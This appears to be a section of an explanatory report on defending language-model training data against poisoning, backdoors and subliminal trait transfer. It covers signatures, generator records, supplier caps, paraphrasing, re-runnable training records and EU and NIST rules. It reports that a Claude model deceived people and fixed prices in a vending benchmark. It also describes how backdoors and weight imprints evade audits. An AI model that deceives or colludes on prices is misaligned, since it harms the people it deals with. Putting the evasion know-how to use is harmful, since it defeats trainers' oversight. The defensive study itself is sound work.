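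## Provenance, independent rewriting and training records

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly in business skills and in standing up to hostile AI agents. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. No attacker was involved. Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to a business-skills dataset whose effect was discovered after deployment, but Anthropic gives no date for the discovery and refers to training environments, which suggests reinforcement learning rather than a fixed set of texts.

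The same training had also taught the model something useful. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but had stopped deceiving people. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

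Other things changed between the two versions, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the dishonesty came from the business training. Andon Labs had seen similar deception in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and some of it came back in a later model, according to its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But Anthropic could remove the suspected cause only because it knew what had gone into the model. The measures below likewise don't require anyone to recognise an imprint in the text.

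### What a signature proves

Provenance is the history of who made a piece of data, what they made it from, and who has handled it since. The simplest tool for protecting that history is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. A supplier can sign the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

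A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would therefore catch a middleman who had swapped a few synonyms, which no reader would notice. It doesn't show what the supplier did before signing. If the owner of the Stanford generator had signed all 98,304 articles, every signature would have been valid, and GPT-2 would still have ended up with the QR code. A supplier can also sign a false account of how it made the data.

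Most web text has no digital signature. A trainer can record a page's address, the download time and a hash of the downloaded content, but these records show only what the page contained at that time.

### A record of the generator

A useful record of model-written text includes the source documents, every prompt (including the system prompt), the sampling settings, any later filtering and a hash of the generator's weights, not just its name. In the QR run, the articles and the prompt would have looked normal, but the hash would not have matched that of the public Llama model. A mismatch does not prove an attack, since many suppliers fine-tune their models for legitimate purposes, but the trainer can ask the supplier to explain it.

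In many subliminal learning experiments, by contrast, the weights would have matched, but an honest record of the system prompt would have included an instruction to love a certain animal.

A checker with the same weights, prompts and random seed can test the record by regenerating some of the texts. If the supplier secretly replaced 1% of the texts, a random sample of 300 would include at least one replacement 95% of the time. Different hardware can change an occasional word, so a single mismatch needs a closer look. If a company offers its generator only through an online service, an outsider can't run this test and has to trust the company about which version produced the text.

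The trainer can also examine the generator itself. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) suggests that tracking provenance and testing the generator for unwanted traits may still work where inspecting the text fails. Testing makes sense for subliminal learning, because the teacher has the preference it passes on, and its answers to direct questions will often show it. The Stanford generator had no such trait, so there was nothing for this kind of test to detect.

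Madl also recommends controlling the training pipeline, for traits that the internal layers carry and that checks of the finished model missed. Madl bases this recommendation on the failure of the other checks and did not test how well provenance works.

### Limits on one supplier's share

A trainer can cap the share of the data that comes from any one supplier. This should work fairly well against a picture written into the weights, because diluting the data with clean text would probably spoil the picture. A cap does little against a backdoor, because a 1% cap on a corpus of 100 million documents still allows one supplier to contribute a million, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250.

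When several models vote on each answer, provenance records allow a stronger guarantee. If the trainer gives all of a supplier's documents to the same model, that supplier can change only one vote. The guarantee then depends on how many suppliers are dishonest, not on how many documents they send. The models may be weaker, though, because each one is trained on a narrower range of sources.

Both limits depend on knowing who the suppliers are. One company can sell under several names, and twenty honest suppliers may all use the same commercial model to paraphrase their articles. The model's owner can then influence all twenty deliveries, so the trainer needs to count the model's total share of the data as well as each supplier's.

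### Rewriting by another model

A trainer can have another model rewrite a supplier's text instead of investigating it. This will probably damage a picture, because a rewriter without information about the picture will make many of the small wording choices differently.

Suppose the supplier's wording pushes a weight up with a strength of 0.0001, and the rewriter keeps 20% of that push, or 0.00002. If the rewriter's own habits push the same weight down with a strength of 0.00005, the weight now falls. For squares where the rewriter's push is stronger, its direction is unrelated to the picture, so about half of them will be wrong. A QR code can't be read with that many errors. With Adam, however, weakening the supplier's push isn't enough on its own. Where the rewriter and the rest of the data barely push a weight, even the remaining 0.00002 can move it by nearly a full step. This is a calculation,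 and an experiment might give different results.

It is safer to have another model rephrase the source articles, so that the supplier's version never enters the training data. This also removes facts that the generator invented or changed, which a faithful rewrite of the supplier's version would keep. The trainer needs a record of the sources to do this. The supplier may still have chosen which articles to include, and Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that selection alone can pass on a trait.

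Rewriting appears to work less well against general traits. Draganov and colleagues found that paraphrasing their altered samples did not reliably remove the samples' effect, and Gisler and colleagues found that a paraphrase can even introduce a trait while keeping the original meaning.

Gisler and colleagues began with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to paraphrase each sentence many times without distorting the meaning. Another model scored every paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less and any containing words related to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. They trained a control copy on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the system prompt.

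They also tried sentences that insulted the animal. For example, a teacher that loved dolphins had to paraphrase a statement that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the student named the animal as its favourite than the control copy did.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
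| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The students came to like dolphins from accurate paraphrases of insults to dolphins. The control copy, which trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults, named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training. Chance could explain that difference, so reading about dolphins wasn't the cause. A second model checked the paraphrases that the first had accepted and rejected only 1 to 2% of them. The researchers read the rejected ones and found that seven had softened or reversed an insult to dolphins and two had done so for eagles.

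The results for dolphins and eagles are convincing, but the others are not. The statistical tests account for variation across the 50 questions, but not for variation between training runs of the student, which could easily produce a difference of two or three points. The system prompt also told the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, which is a stronger influence than a quiet bias would be.

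Blank and colleagues got a similar result in an open model. A Llama 3.1 8B teacher paraphrased Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and passed on a preference for tigers. They found that a single steering vector accounted for the transfer, as with number lists.

In both experiments the biased model did the paraphrasing, so they don't show that a trait in a supplier's text survives rewriting by an unbiased model. But they show that the rewriter is a new supplier, and that checking its output for accuracy is not enough to make that output trustworthy. If the rewriter's owner had trained it as Thrush and colleagues trained theirs, its output could replace the picture that the original text would have written into the weights with a different one.

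The trainer can reduce this risk by running the rewriter on its own computers, with public weights and its own prompts, and by picking a model from a different family than the target. Gisler and colleagues tested only a teacher and student of the same model, and using a different family would probably weaken the transfer without ruling it out. Dividing the articles equally between two unrelated rewriters halves what either one can contribute. Training trial models on the text before and after rewriting would show whether a measurable effect has disappeared.

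Rewriting also has a price. It can introduce errors, and it can remove the style or precision that made the text worth buying.

### Records that a checker can re-run

A trainer may claim to have used certain data when it used something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how an outside checker could test the claim. The trainer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

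Before training starts, the trainer has to calculate a random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The seed is a hash H of the training texts d₁ to dₐ and a random number r that the trainer picks. It determines both the starting weights and the order of the texts. Without this rule, a dishonest trainer could take a finished model, design texts whose gradients lead to its weights, and present them as the training data. The rule means that changing one character of one text changes the starting weights and the order of the texts, so a trainer designing a text can't know what weights the model will have when it trains on that text.

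The checker then looks for signs that the model really trained on each stretch of data. Choi and colleagues measure how well the model has memorised a text d at a checkpoint W by

M(d, W) = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out texts is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.3 to 3.0. M then rises from −0.1 to 0.2. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, M was highest on average at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the texts, then slowly declined. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. Testing 1% of the texts is enough, and Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3% of the compute used for training.

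The most direct check is to train again from one checkpoint to the next. The result never matches exactly, because of small differences in how hardware does arithmetic, so the checker calculates

error = distance between the two results / average distance that each moved

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The checker accepts the segment if the error is no larger than hardware differences would explain.

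Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of cheating in a GPT-2 run with 18 segments. In one, the trainer secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of a segment's data. The memorisation test missed this, since the checker can't test texts it doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it exposed the difference. In another, the trainer left out some of the texts it claimed to have used, and the memorisation test could detect even a 5% omission.

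If nothing points to a suspicious segment, the checker has to choose at random. Re-running three of the 18 segments would have a one-in-six chance of finding secret data hidden in a single segment. If the trainer had added data to half of the segments, the chance of finding some of it would be about 90%.

### Why an accurate record can describe harmful data

These checks guard against a dishonest trainer, but a dishonest supplier can imprint a model even when the trainer truthfully reports every text, setting and checkpoint. If a checker retrained GPT-2 on the articles from the QR run, the same QR code should appear, and the match would confirm that the record was correct.

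The random seed is a weaker defence against texts that steer the weights than it was in 2023. Choi and colleagues designed it to stop such texts, but they excluded texts that would steer the weights in the same direction over many different training runs, which they knew of no way to make at the time. Bouaziz and colleagues have since used crafted texts to teach secret responses to models with new random weights, even when the texts were scattered through the data at random. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from an existing model, so the seed can only change the order of the texts, which probably has little effect on a picture like the QR code.

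A dishonest trainer could also write a small picture directly into the finished weights. If every weight had moved equally far, reversing half of the 441 movements would shift the finished weights by only about 0.3% of the total distance that GPT-2's weights had moved. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes this small or the small additions of data that insert a backdoor. The method also requires the trainer to show confidential data to the checker, who needs suitable hardware.

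Training records are more useful once somebody has found a problem. With 18 checkpoints, an auditor can find the segment of training in which a trait first appeared with at most five tests, if the trait persists once it appears. This works best when the trainer used one dataset after another. Random ordering makes a record hard to forge, but it also spreads each supplier's texts over the whole run, so finding the segment would not identify the supplier.

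The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its training text during training, so nobody can hash that text in advance. If Opus 4.7 learned its business skills that way, this kind of record could not have certified the training. The most useful record would cover the tasks and how the graders scored the answers.

### What laws and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, which the article calls "data poisoning".

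This duty does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that the EU already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

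Article 15 leaves the choice of tests to the provider. Trial training might reveal an imprint that a keyword filter would probably miss. A company that builds a hiring system on somebody else's language model may never see the model's training text. The clause on poisoning concerns deliberate manipulation, so it would not cover an accident like the one with Opus 4.7.

Companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a date the amendment did not change, as ComplexDiscovery reported.

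Under the official template, the summary must list the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and the models that generated synthetic data. For the QR run, a truthful summary would have named Wikipedia and a version of Llama. The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, including the data's provenance, and the AI Office can request this documentation. Neither document has to include a hash of the generator's weights, which would have shown that somebody had altered the model.

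The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. This voluntary guidance classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and covers poisoned training data and backdoors. It recommends that publishers of web datasets provide hashes so that trainers can check what they download. This check would detect pages that were replaced after the publisher listed them, for example by someone who bought an expired domain. It would not detect an imprint already in the pages when the publisher calculated the hashes, because every hash would match.
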